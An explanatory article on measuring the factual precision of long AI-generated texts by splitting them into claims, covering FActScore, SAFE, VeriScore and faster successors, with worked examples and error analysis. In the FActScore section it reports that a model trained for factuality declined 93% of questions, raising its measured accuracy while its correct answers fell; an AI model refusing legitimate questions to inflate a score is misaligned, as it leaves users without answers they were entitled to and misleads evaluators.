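# Scoring the factual precision of long texts by splitting them into claims and checking all or a sample

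## What a claim-level score measures

A claim-level factuality score measures how much of a long text agrees with a chosen body of evidence. An evaluator splits the text into short statements, looks up evidence for each one, judges whether the evidence supports it, and reports the share of statements that are supported. Researchers devised these scores for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can mix correct and invented details in the same fluent paragraph. The best-known versions are FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024). Researchers use them to compare models, and some now apply the same procedure to research reports that AI systems compile from web searches.

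### One verdict for a whole text

A single true-or-false verdict is enough for a one-line answer, but it can hide large differences between longer texts. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators split biographies written by ChatGPT into separate pieces of information, about 35 per biography or 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces and not others. If one unsupported detail made a whole text count as false, two of their example texts would both score zero, although the evidence supports two thirds of the statements in one and a tenth in the other.

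The strict rule also gets harsher as texts get longer. Suppose each statement has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the rest. A text of 35 statements then has about a 17% chance of containing no errors, and a text of 200 statements has about a 1 in 28,500 chance. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual odds are probably better. Still, most long reports would fail, and a report with one error would get the same verdict as a report with fifty.

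Min and colleagues think a middle label such as "partly supported" does not help much, because its definition is subjective and annotators may not agree on it. But programs that split sentences into smaller statements make mistakes. For that reason, when Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a test set of statements from AI-written research reports in *DeepFact*, they kept whole sentences as their unit and failed a sentence if any part of it failed.

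Which of two models looks better can depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. In a chart published with GPT-5, OpenAI reports both error rates for ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. Its earlier models o3 and GPT-4o have nearly the same share of incorrect claims (12.7% and 12.9%), but o3 has a slightly higher share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). It also makes more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8), and a model that makes more claims has more chances to get something badly wrong.

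### Content units

Grading a text by small units of content comes from research on summaries. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) observed that people who summarize the same documents write different but equally good summaries. Their "Pyramid method" therefore uses several human summaries. Annotators look for pieces of content, none longer than a clause, that recur across the summaries, and weight each piece by the number of summaries that contain it. In four summaries of news about the Lockerbie bombing, the unit "two Libyans were officially accused of the Lockerbie bombing" had weight 4, and the date of the indictment, 1991, had weight 3.

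A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total that the same number of units could have reached. If a summary has two units, of weights 4 and 2, and the two heaviest units in the pool each have weight 4, the score is 6/8. The evaluator can also see which heavy units are missing.

Min and colleagues say they modeled their "atomic facts" on these units, but they made two changes. They split the text under evaluation and check each piece against a body of evidence, whereas the Pyramid method gives no credit to a unit that no human summarizer used, whether or not it is true. They also count every piece equally.

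Neither tradition has settled what one unit is. Nenkova and Passonneau deliberately gave no definition of meaning and let the annotation procedure decide. Later researchers proposed "atomic content units", which need no further splitting to be unambiguous, but *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that this definition is still ambiguous. Others tried to automate the splitting. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) surveys these attempts, including a system that uses a language-analysis program to extract triplets in place of the human units. "Two Libyans were indicted in 1991" can be one unit or two, depending on who or what splits the text, so any score that divides by the number of units depends on that choice.

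### The four steps

1. **Split the text.** A *claim* is a short statement, taken from a longer text, that a reader can check alone; papers also say atomic fact, atomic claim or subclaim. *Decomposition* is the step that turns the text into claims, usually with a language model, and the *claim list* is everything that this step produces from one text.
2. **Find evidence.** The *knowledge source* is the body of evidence for the check, such as Wikipedia, web search results or a collection of scientific papers. A search program normally retrieves a few passages from it for each claim.
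3. **Judge each claim.** The *checker* is the person or model that decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. **Average.** The evaluator divides the number of supported claims by the length of the claim list. The result is the text's *factual precision*, the share of its claims that the knowledge source supports.

Automatic versions of steps 2 and 3 can be very simple. According to *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), the FActScore software retrieves the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for a claim, then prompts a model with the passages, the claim, and the question "True or False?", in that order. It takes the first "True" or "False" in the model's reply as the verdict.

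After a text is split into claims, the claims often need *decontextualization*, which means rewriting them so that they can be understood and checked without the original text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses a dialogue about the musician George Harrison, in which the system answers a question about his age with "he was 25 years old". This sentence can't be checked alone because "he" could be anyone. Replacing "he" with "George Harrison" isn't enough, because everyone who reaches 26 was once 25 and the sentence doesn't specify when. The checkable version is that Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. The passage supplied in the paper gives a birth date of February 1943 and a release date of November 1968, so the checker still has to subtract to verify his age.

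An evaluator who scores many texts can average the scores of the texts or pool all their claims and compute one share. If one text has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 200 claims, 190 of them supported, the mean score is 97.5%, while the pooled share is 200 out of 210, or 95.2%. Min and colleagues average per text and leave out the prompts that a model declined to answer.

### Precision and recall on one paragraph

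Take an invented paragraph: "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. It carries two lanes of traffic over the River Wend, and its designer, Edith Lowe, also built the town's railway station." A reasonable decomposition gives five claims:

- The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931.
- The Harrow Bridge carries two lanes of traffic.
- The Harrow Bridge crosses the River Wend.
- Edith Lowe designed the Harrow Bridge.
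- Edith Lowe built the railway station of the town with the Harrow Bridge.

Let the knowledge source be a county history that confirms the first four and contains nothing about the station. With *S* for the number of supported claims and *n* for the length of the claim list,

precision = *S* / *n* = 4/5 = 80%.

*Factual recall* is the share of the facts a complete answer should contain that the text does contain. It needs a second list, of reference facts, and somebody has to draw that list up. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, retrieve documents about the question, have a language model extract the facts in them, and keep those it rates as most relevant and central. Suppose a list of this sort for the bridge has eight entries: the opening date, the river, the designer, a flood in 1958 that destroyed a span, the two-year closure that followed, the new steel deck, the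 end of tolls in 1974, and the bridge's listing as a monument. With *m* for the length of this reference list and *C* for the number of its facts that the text covers,

recall = *C* / *m* = 3/8 = 37.5%.

*S* is 4 but *C* is 3 because the claim about the two lanes is supported but is not among the eight reference facts. Some papers combine precision and recall in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 51% here.

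A writer can raise precision by writing less. If the paragraph stopped after its first sentence, precision would be 100% and recall 12.5%.

A simpler substitute for recall replaces the reference list with a target number of supported claims, *K*. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines it as the number of supported claims, *S*, divided by *K*, capped at 1. With a target of eight, the bridge example scores 4/8, or 50%. Adding four supported but trivial claims about the paint and the handrails would raise the score to 100%, even though the text would still not mention the flood. This version therefore measures length as much as completeness. Jafari and colleagues criticize it on related grounds, because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and nobody can infer it reliably from how much models tend to write.

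### Supported and true

The station claim failed because the county history has nothing on it, but Edith Lowe may well have built the station. If the history had named another builder, the claim would also have failed and the precision would still be 80%. Some evaluators separate these cases. Jafari and colleagues label claims as supported, contradicted or not supported. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, has separate rates for claims that outside evidence verifies, claims absent from the sources the report cites, and claims that nobody could verify from outside.

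A claim can also be supported but false, when the source is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues count a passage P as supporting a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". Whether P deserves belief is a separate question that needs its own measure. Min and colleagues make the same distinction and score claims against a source that the text's users consider reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, applies the distinction to reports with citations, where a checker can test either whether a claim is true or whether the cited evidence entails it.

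In research reports, there is a large difference between a claim being supported by its source and being true. Huang and colleagues object to checking claims only against a report's own citations, because the cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and because many claims combine information from several documents and carry no citation. They check claims against the wider literature instead, which comes closer to testing whether a claim is true but makes a verdict much harder to reach.

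A precision score also depends on how much of the source the checker sees. One of Min and colleagues' annotators marked as unsupported a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*. His own Wikipedia page did not mention it, but the page on *Românul* did. Retrieval can cause the same problem on a larger scale. When Jafari and colleagues scored biographies by six models against a limited set of retrieved documents, precision was between 6% and 14%, and most of the failures were "not supported" rather than "contradicted". In Min and colleagues' 2023 study, where people searched Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58%. The two studies used different models, splitting methods and checkers, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but narrow evidence seems a likelier explanation than newer models inventing six of every seven claims. A precision score means little unless it is reported with the knowledge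 source and how the checker searched it.

### A report with 200 claims

Suppose an AI system writes a long research report on whether a coastal town should build a sea wall. Decomposition yields 200 claims, and the knowledge source supports 190 of them, so the report's factual precision is 95%. The score is the same whether the ten unsupported claims are all engineers' middle initials or include the cost estimate on which the recommendation rests.

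The score is 95% if the claim list is correct, the checker makes no mistakes and every claim is checked. In practice an evaluator can't be certain of any of these conditions, and a failure in any one can change the score.

The precision score depends on how the report is split into claims. If a coarser split joined the 190 supported claims in pairs and left the ten unsupported ones alone, the list would have 105 claims, and the same report's precision would fall from 95% to 95/105, or 90.5%. The splitter may also distort or omit claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 machine-made claims with the 15 responses they came from. One claim misstated its response, 13 could not be understood on their own, and the list left out three claims. That is a good result, but the researchers were checking their own system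 on responses of about 27 claims each, and a 200-claim report has more context for a splitter to lose.

A checker's *sensitivity* is the probability that it accepts a supported claim, and its *specificity* is the probability that it rejects an unsupported one. If both were 90%, we would expect the checker to accept 171 of the 190 supported claims and one of the ten others, giving the report a score of 86%. Real checkers vary a good deal. Lage and Ostermann had four open models check the same biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, and the resulting scores ranged from 42.8% to 67.1%. Human annotators had scored the biographies at 42.5%. Human experts err too. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those they gave to PhD-level specialists, who judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so even if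 the experts had wrongly rejected every sound claim, they would still have accepted about a quarter of the false ones.

Checking a single claim in a research report can take hours, according to Huang and colleagues. At one hour each, the 200 claims in the sea-wall report would take five working weeks. An evaluator may check only a random sample to save time, but the score then depends on which claims are drawn. A random 20 of the 200 claims will include none of the ten unsupported ones about a third of the time. An honest report of a score from a sample therefore includes a *confidence interval*, a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%.

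Even if the splitting and judging were perfect and every claim were checked, precision would not capture two defects, omission and vagueness. If the report omitted that the town's insurer has already refused to cover the wall, precision would not change, because the omitted fact is not on the claim list. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that claims too vague to check are also left out of the score.

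Splitting a text into claims can also lose the links between them. Suppose the report says, "The town flooded in 2011 because the council had cut the dredging budget in 2009." If this is split into "The town flooded in 2011" and "The council cut the dredging budget in 2009", the archives support both claims, but the list omits the causal link, which may be the only doubtful part and the reason for the whole recommendation. Nenkova and Passonneau acknowledged a version of this problem in 2004, when they wrote that their method ignores the order of content units and their dependence on one another.

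## FActScore: definition, human study and automatic estimate

Min and colleagues defined FActScore as a quantity that people measure by hand, then built a program to estimate it. Later papers often report the program's output as FActScore, so it helps to distinguish the estimate from the human measurement.

### The formula

Take a response *y* whose claim list is *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and a knowledge source *C*. The score of the response is

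*f*(*y*) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ I[*C* supports *a*ᵢ],

where I[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. This is the same *S*/*n* as in the bridge example. The score of a model *M* is the mean of *f* over a set of prompts *x*:

FActScore(*M*) = E[*f*(*M*ₓ) | *M* responds to *x*].

Here *M*ₓ is the model's response to the prompt *x*, and the condition after the bar excludes refusals.

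Leaving out refusals can make a model look better than it is. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts in the 2023 study and scored 58.3%. If each refusal had counted as zero, it would have scored 50.0%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, on a test of short factual questions that also leaves out refusals. Training meant to make a model more factual raised its accuracy from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the trained model declined 93% of the 500 questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score.

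According to the package's instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the released software by default lowers the score of a response with fewer than ten claims. The formula has no such rule, so two papers that both report a FActScore may have computed it differently if their responses were short.

The formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues state these assumptions, and they chose to score biographies against Wikipedia because they thought this pairing came reasonably close to meeting all three.

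### The human study

Min and colleagues prompted three systems with "Tell me a bio of" and a person's name. The systems were OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. The 183 names came from Wikidata, a database of structured facts, and each person had a Wikipedia page. They sorted people into 20 groups, by five levels of fame and four regions of the world, and drew evenly from the groups. Obscure people probably make up a much larger share of the sample than of the people users normally ask about, and the average scores depend on that mix.

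InstructGPT drafted the claim lists and annotators corrected them, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers, paid $15 to $25 an hour, then searched the English Wikipedia for each claim and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person. This cost about $4 per response. For 10% of the data, two fact-checkers independently checked each response.

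| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per response | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Agreement between two fact-checkers | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

Scores were much lower for less famous people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the least famous. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could search the web. All three systems did worse on claims that came later in the text. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because the facts that usually come first, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and because an early mistake can lead to further ones. A test with one-line answers would miss these later errors.

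The researchers were surprised that PerplexityAI scored only 71.5%, since copying the right Wikipedia page would have earned a perfect score. They examined 30 of its unsupported claims. Thirteen contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. For another seven, they had to read a whole page to find that the claim was unsupported, often because the page would have mentioned the fact if it were true. Five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia, such as a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman presented as fact. Three were annotation errors, one was irrelevant and one was marked unsupported because of a mistake in Wikipedia. So ten of the 30 were not clear factual errors by the system. Its citations also did not help identify supported sentences, since 36.0% of those had a citation, compared with 37.6% of unsupported sentences.

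### Where the assumptions fail

The agreement figures suggest that the first assumption mostly holds for biographies. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements between fact-checkers to claims that are open to debate. For example, careful readers can disagree on whether Wikipedia supports the claim that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. Many people know him as the inventor of the metal detector, and his Wikipedia article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but the article credits Alexander Graham Bell with an earlier metal detector.

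Agreement can be much lower. Two members of Amatya's team labeled 300 claims from biographies and answers to general questions, working from fixed sets of search results. They agreed on 78% of the verdicts about web evidence, and both thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Their sample held equal numbers of claims that an automatic checker had accepted and rejected, which probably made it harder to label than an ordinary response. Min and colleagues say that the score does not suit nuanced or debatable text. In the sea-wall report, for example, any verdict on a sentence such as "the wall is the town's best option" would be debatable.

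The second assumption, that all claims deserve equal weight, fails even within a single sentence. One biography listed three television programs in which the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared, and the sentence was split into eight claims. "ASAP is a TV show" counted as much as "She has appeared in ASAP". Wikipedia did not support her appearance in the other two programs, so the fact-checkers marked the statements that those two are TV shows as irrelevant, although they are true. Two wrong credits caused four failures, and the sentence scored 4/8. Equal weighting also makes a statement that the splitter cuts into five claims count five times as much as one it leaves whole. Changing the weights would not account for missing facts. For example, one biography of Mary I of England has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession.

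Irrelevant claims lower the human score because they stay in the denominator. ChatGPT's score of 58.3% is its published 50.0% share of supported claims divided by the 85.8% of prompts it answered. Without the irrelevant claims, the scores would be roughly 49% for InstructGPT, 65% for ChatGPT and 85% for PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI would gain the most because it often copied search results about something else. For example, it described the actor William Estes when asked about John Estes.

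The automatic program has no "irrelevant" label, so the opposite problem can arise. Amatya and colleagues point out that automatic scores of this kind credit an off-topic claim as long as the evidence supports it. One model they tested said it had no information on the garden designer Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. Web evidence supported nearly all the claims in this description, and the response scored 0.93 out of 1 on a factuality measure the researchers were testing as a training signal.

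The third assumption is that the source is consistent. Wikipedia gives two different years for the start of Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See, so a claim about it can pass or fail depending on where the checker looks. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated how common such conflicts are in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia and used a search program to flag possible contradictions. It flagged 44, and they confirmed 23 by hand, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher because the program can miss contradictions. In a larger collection of contradictions they assembled, more than half were mismatched numbers. Many of these were off by one, often in years, which are common in biographies.

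A 3% conflict rate hardly matters when systems score between 42% and 72%, but choosing a different source can matter far more. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare people and found support for only three, which they took as a sign that Wikipedia covers people well. Amatya and colleagues found a larger difference between sources in biographies by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its precision was 35.1% against web search results and 14.0% against passages from each person's Wikipedia article. On their figures, about three in ten of the claims that failed against Wikipedia had passed against the web. The studies probably differ partly because the 2023 fact-checkers could search all of Wikipedia, while the 2026 program used passages from a single article. Changing the source also changed how models compared. Two versions of Llama with extra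 factuality training scored slightly below the original on web evidence, but both scored above it on Wikipedia, one of them by a statistically significant margin.

### Four ways to check a claim automatically

Min and colleagues went on to score 6,500 further biographies, which would have cost about 26,000 dollars by hand. Their program takes InstructGPT's claim lists without human correction, and they tried four ways of checking the claims:

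1. With no context, a language model receives the claim followed by "True or False?" and has to rely on what it learned in training. If the model exposes its probabilities, the program compares those of "True" and "False". Otherwise it reads the reply.
2. With retrieval, the prompt also contains five Wikipedia passages, all from the person's own page.
3. Nonparametric probability does without the question. The program hides each word or word fragment of the claim in turn, and a second model, which predicts hidden text by matching it against a reference text, estimates how likely the hidden piece is. If the average probability passes a threshold of 0.3, the program accepts the claim.
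4. The ensemble accepts a claim only if retrieval and nonparametric probability both accept it.

The third, nonparametric method catches some errors that the first two miss. For example, the language model accepted the claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" even with passages in the prompt, apparently because of the name. The nonparametric method rejected it because the text describes Oboh as a Canadian architect.

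Min and colleagues ran the language-model steps with ChatGPT and with Inst-LLaMA, a smaller open model trained to follow instructions. They measured quality by what they call the error rate, the difference between the program's score and the human fact-checkers' score. The table shows the estimated scores in percent, with the error rate in brackets.

| Checker | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
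|---|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checkers | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Inst-LLaMA, no context | 49.6 (7.1) | 50.5 (7.8) | 36.8 (34.7) |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| Nonparametric probability | 57.3 (14.8) | 72.0 (13.7) | 72.9 (1.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA, ensemble | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| ChatGPT, no context | 82.1 (39.6) | 90.1 (31.7) | 74.8 (3.3) |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
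| ChatGPT, ensemble | 37.3 (5.2) | 53.6 (4.7) | 62.8 (8.7) |

### What "an error rate under 2%" means

The paper's summary reports an error rate below 2% for the program. This figure is the gap between two averages, not the share of wrong verdicts. No single checker in the table keeps the gap below 2 points for all three systems. The Inst-LLaMA ensemble does so for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and a method without the ensemble does so for PerplexityAI. The checker with the most even results, ChatGPT with retrieval, is off by up to 6.8 points.

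Min and colleagues could pick the best checker for each system because they had human scores, which someone scoring a new model lacks. For new models, they recommend running both of the best variants and reporting how well the results correlate. This is sensible, but two estimators can correlate well and both be wrong.

A small gap between the estimated and human scores isn't strong evidence of good checking. A checker that accepted half of all claims at random would be off by 7.5 points on InstructGPT and 8.3 on ChatGPT, less than Inst-LLaMA with retrieval on both. Inst-LLaMA with retrieval also has the smallest gap in the table, 0.1, but it ranks ChatGPT above PerplexityAI, while the humans ranked PerplexityAI higher.

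The paper's appendix evaluates the checker's verdicts on individual claims, using the claim lists that humans had corrected. It reports an F1 score for spotting unsupported claims, which combines the share of the checker's rejections that are right with the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

| Checker | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
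| Reject every claim | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| Inst-LLaMA, ensemble | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

On ChatGPT's biographies, the ensemble has a much smaller error rate (0.4 against 6.8) but is worse at judging individual claims. Its F1 of 70.5 implies that at least about 19 in 100 of its verdicts were wrong. If *p* is the share of claims that are unsupported, a checker that rejects everything has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That F1 is 58.3% here, so *p* is about 41%. For a given F1, the ensemble makes the fewest mistakes if it wrongly accepts some unsupported claims but never rejects a supported one. In that case, an F1 of 70.5 means missing 46% of the unsupported claims, which is about 19 of every 100 claims. The ensemble's average was still off by less than half a point because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel in an average.

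By the same arithmetic, ChatGPT with retrieval misjudged between 14 and 20 in 100 claims. Min and colleagues report that most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. It made too few wrong rejections to cancel these out, so its average score came out too high.

Both checkers did worst on PerplexityAI, the system with the fewest unsupported claims. The method may therefore be less reliable on better systems, though three systems are too few to establish a trend.

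Most of the mistakes seem to come from the retrieved evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT with retrieval, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained nothing that settled the claim. For instance, a checker may need the whole page to reject a claim that an actor appeared in a certain film. In another 17%, irrelevant passages misled ChatGPT, although it judged correctly when given only the relevant one. Changing the search method made almost no difference.

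The error rate may also not hold for other subjects. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarize ten papers on language processing and checked the summaries against an archive of such papers. The human score was 66.2% and the program's was 73.6%. They call this 7.4-point gap comparable to the gaps for biographies. It falls within the range in the table, but it is nearly four times the headline figure, and ten prompts are too few to establish the usual gap.

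### The estimate with newer open models

InstructGPT and the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and PerplexityAI are now outdated, and so are their scores. The method and the prompts are still in use. Amatya and colleagues used 495 of the prompts in 2026. Lage and Ostermann rebuilt the program in 2025 so that it can run on any model from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. They tested four newer open models as checkers on the claims from the 2023 human study. All four used retrieval, and the table shows their scores in percent.

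| Checker | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies | Sum of the three gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checkers | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

(Lage and Ostermann subtract the estimate from the human score, so the negative errors in their paper are overestimates, although their text describes them the other way round.)

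All four checkers ranked the systems in the same order as the humans, but none came within 2 points of the human scores on all three. Qwen was off by 0.3 points on InstructGPT but by 18.9 on PerplexityAI, so a small error on one system is little evidence that a checker is accurate on others. All four also understated the differences between systems. The human scores for InstructGPT and PerplexityAI differed by 29 points, while Gemma's differed by 18.5 and Qwen's by only 10. An evaluator who relied on Qwen would greatly underestimate how much adding a search engine helped.

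To evaluate the splitting step, Lage and Ostermann scored each open model's claims by their similarity in meaning to the human-corrected ones. Gemma and Olmo did best, averaging 0.867 and 0.864. The measure matches each model-generated claim to the closest human-corrected one, so it doesn't penalize models for leaving claims out.

They then ran the whole program, with Olmo to split and Gemma to check, on biographies by ten models that Min and colleagues had already scored. The new scores correlate above 0.99 with the old ones but are much lower. GPT-4 scores 50.1%, whereas the two best 2023 estimators gave it 73.1% (ChatGPT with retrieval) and 59.9% (the Inst-LLaMA ensemble). Correlation doesn't reflect this gap because it would stay the same if every score shrank by a third. It can also be high when estimators rank the top models differently. The two 2023 estimators correlate at 0.99, but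 one scores GPT-4 slightly above ChatGPT and the other slightly below. The estimate is therefore good for ranking models that are far apart, but it does not show what share of a model's claims Wikipedia supports, and scores from different setups should not be compared.

Newer systems are harder to evaluate with FActScore because they make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives gpt-5-thinking an average hallucination rate of 3.7% on the FActScore prompts with browsing disabled and 1.0% with browsing enabled. Hallucination rate is a different measure, so 3.7% does not translate into a FActScore of 96.3%. But if errors are this rare, an automatic estimate that is off by 5 points can't rank such models. Also, at least 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia, which FActScore checks claims against, contradict something else in it.

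## Checking claims against the web: SAFE, VeriScore and later systems

FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, which suits biographies but covers many other subjects thinly. In 2024 Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims against Google Search results. They also released LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics that GPT-4 wrote to elicit long answers. Later researchers kept SAFE's basic method but changed which claims to check, how many model calls to use, and how much of each web page the checker reads.

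### SAFE step by step

SAFE uses a language model at every stage:

1. The model lists the claims in each sentence of the response. As Song, Kim and Iyyer point out in *VERISCORE* (2024), the prompt for this step is FActScore's with a short task description added.
2. The model decontextualizes each claim, rewriting it to stand alone.
3. The model tests whether the claim is relevant to the question, and SAFE drops it if it isn't.
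4. The model writes a search query based on the claim and the search results so far. Google returns snippets, the short extracts that appear under each link. As Fan, Delsad and colleagues explain in *HALLUHARD* (2026), SAFE takes this step five times per claim.
5. The model reasons over the snippets and decides whether they support the claim.

Because the searches run one after another, each query can use the results of the previous search. If the first search for the Harrow Bridge returned a bridge in another county, the next query could add "River Wend".

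SAFE needs many model calls. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) counts them for a response with *N* sentences and *M* claims, with *q* searches per claim. SAFE makes *N* calls to split the text, 2*M* to rewrite and test the claims, *qM* to write queries and *M* to judge the claims, or *N* + (3 + *q*)*M* in total. At five searches per claim, a response with 19 sentences and 57 claims would take 19 + 8 × 57 = 475 calls and 285 web searches. FActScore would need 76 calls and no web searches, because it searches a local copy of Wikipedia.

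Song and colleagues also criticize SAFE's rewriting and relevance-testing steps. With GPT-4 in 2024, the two steps took 35 minutes per 100 claims when run one claim at a time. The relevance test also threw out claims that SAFE should have checked. SAFE was meant for many subjects, but its designers had validated it only on FActScore's biographies.

### VeriScore: skipping what nobody can check

Biographies consist almost entirely of facts, but most long answers also contain advice, opinions, analogies and hypothetical examples. SAFE turns these into claims too. Song and colleagues found "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" in its claim lists. Opinions usually lower the score because they fail for lack of evidence, and truisms usually raise it because they pass, although neither has much to do with how factual the answer is.

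VeriScore extracts only *verifiable* claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. The model extracts claims sentence by sentence, but its prompt also includes up to three sentences before the current one, one sentence after it, and the original question. It can therefore replace "he" with a name while extracting the claim, so VeriScore needs no separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses the claim as its only search query and gives the checker up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link.

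How much VeriScore filters out depends on the kind of text. It extracted an average of 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 from creative stories.

Song and colleagues showed three people the claim lists that SAFE and VeriScore produced for 120 texts and asked them to choose, for each text, the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. The raters preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments, but the question matched VeriScore's design goal and did not ask whether a list left anything out. To save time and money, the researchers also ran SAFE without its relevance test, the step most likely to have removed irrelevant claims.

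In a second study, people judged 320 of VeriScore's claims against the search results and found that the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. So when it labels a claim unsupported, the ten search snippets were most likely inconclusive.

Song and colleagues spent $1,038 running VeriScore with commercial models on 400 answers by GPT-4o, or about $2.60 per answer. To reduce the cost, they trained two small open models to imitate the commercial ones, one to extract claims and one to check them. The small checker reached an F1 score of 0.84 against the human verdicts.

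### Fewer calls: VeriFastScore and FaStfact

VeriScore is slow even with a single query per claim. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *VERIFASTSCORE* that an average response of 14 sentences produced 23 claims. Scoring it took 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls to check them, about 100 seconds in total.

VeriFastScore, by Rajendhran and colleagues, uses one model call per response. It searches Google for each sentence of the response before extracting any claims, and pools the results, about 186 snippets for an average response. It then puts the response and the snippets into a single prompt, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, lists the claims and marks each as supported or unsupported. They trained the model on VeriScore's output because prompting alone didn't work. GPT-4o, with a few examples in the prompt, produced scores that correlated at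 only 0.33 with VeriScore's.

The trained model's scores correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's, and the whole process is 6.6 times faster. Agreement on individual claims is weaker. Of the claims VeriScore found, the model gave the same verdict on 66%, gave a different verdict on 17.6% and missed 15%, so the two systems agreed on about 79% of the claims they both found. VeriScore had marked 59% of the claims in this test as supported, so always answering "supported" would have produced 59% agreement. These figures measure how well VeriFastScore copies VeriScore, and a perfect copy would repeat VeriScore's errors.

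FaStfact, by Wan and colleagues, cuts costs in a different way. It gives the model a chunk of many sentences at a time, and in the same call the model lists the claims and labels each one from memory. The labels include the definite "Supported" and "Non-supported" as well as "Likely Supported" and "Unsure". FaStfact skips the search only if the label is definite and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold.

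Checking claims from memory is risky. Without evidence, ChatGPT scored InstructGPT's biographies nearly twice as high as the human fact-checkers did. FaStfact's confidence threshold is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

For the remaining claims, FaStfact fetches whole web pages and gives the checker the passages that best match the claim. Pages averaged 7,054 words, and snippets averaged 24. Wan and colleagues give the example of a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets contained growth figures for scattered years and quarters, and its checker found too little evidence to decide. FaStfact found a table with sales of 297 million phones in 2010 and 1,424 million in 2015. Its checker calculated growth of 59% in the first year and 14% in the last, and rejected the claim.

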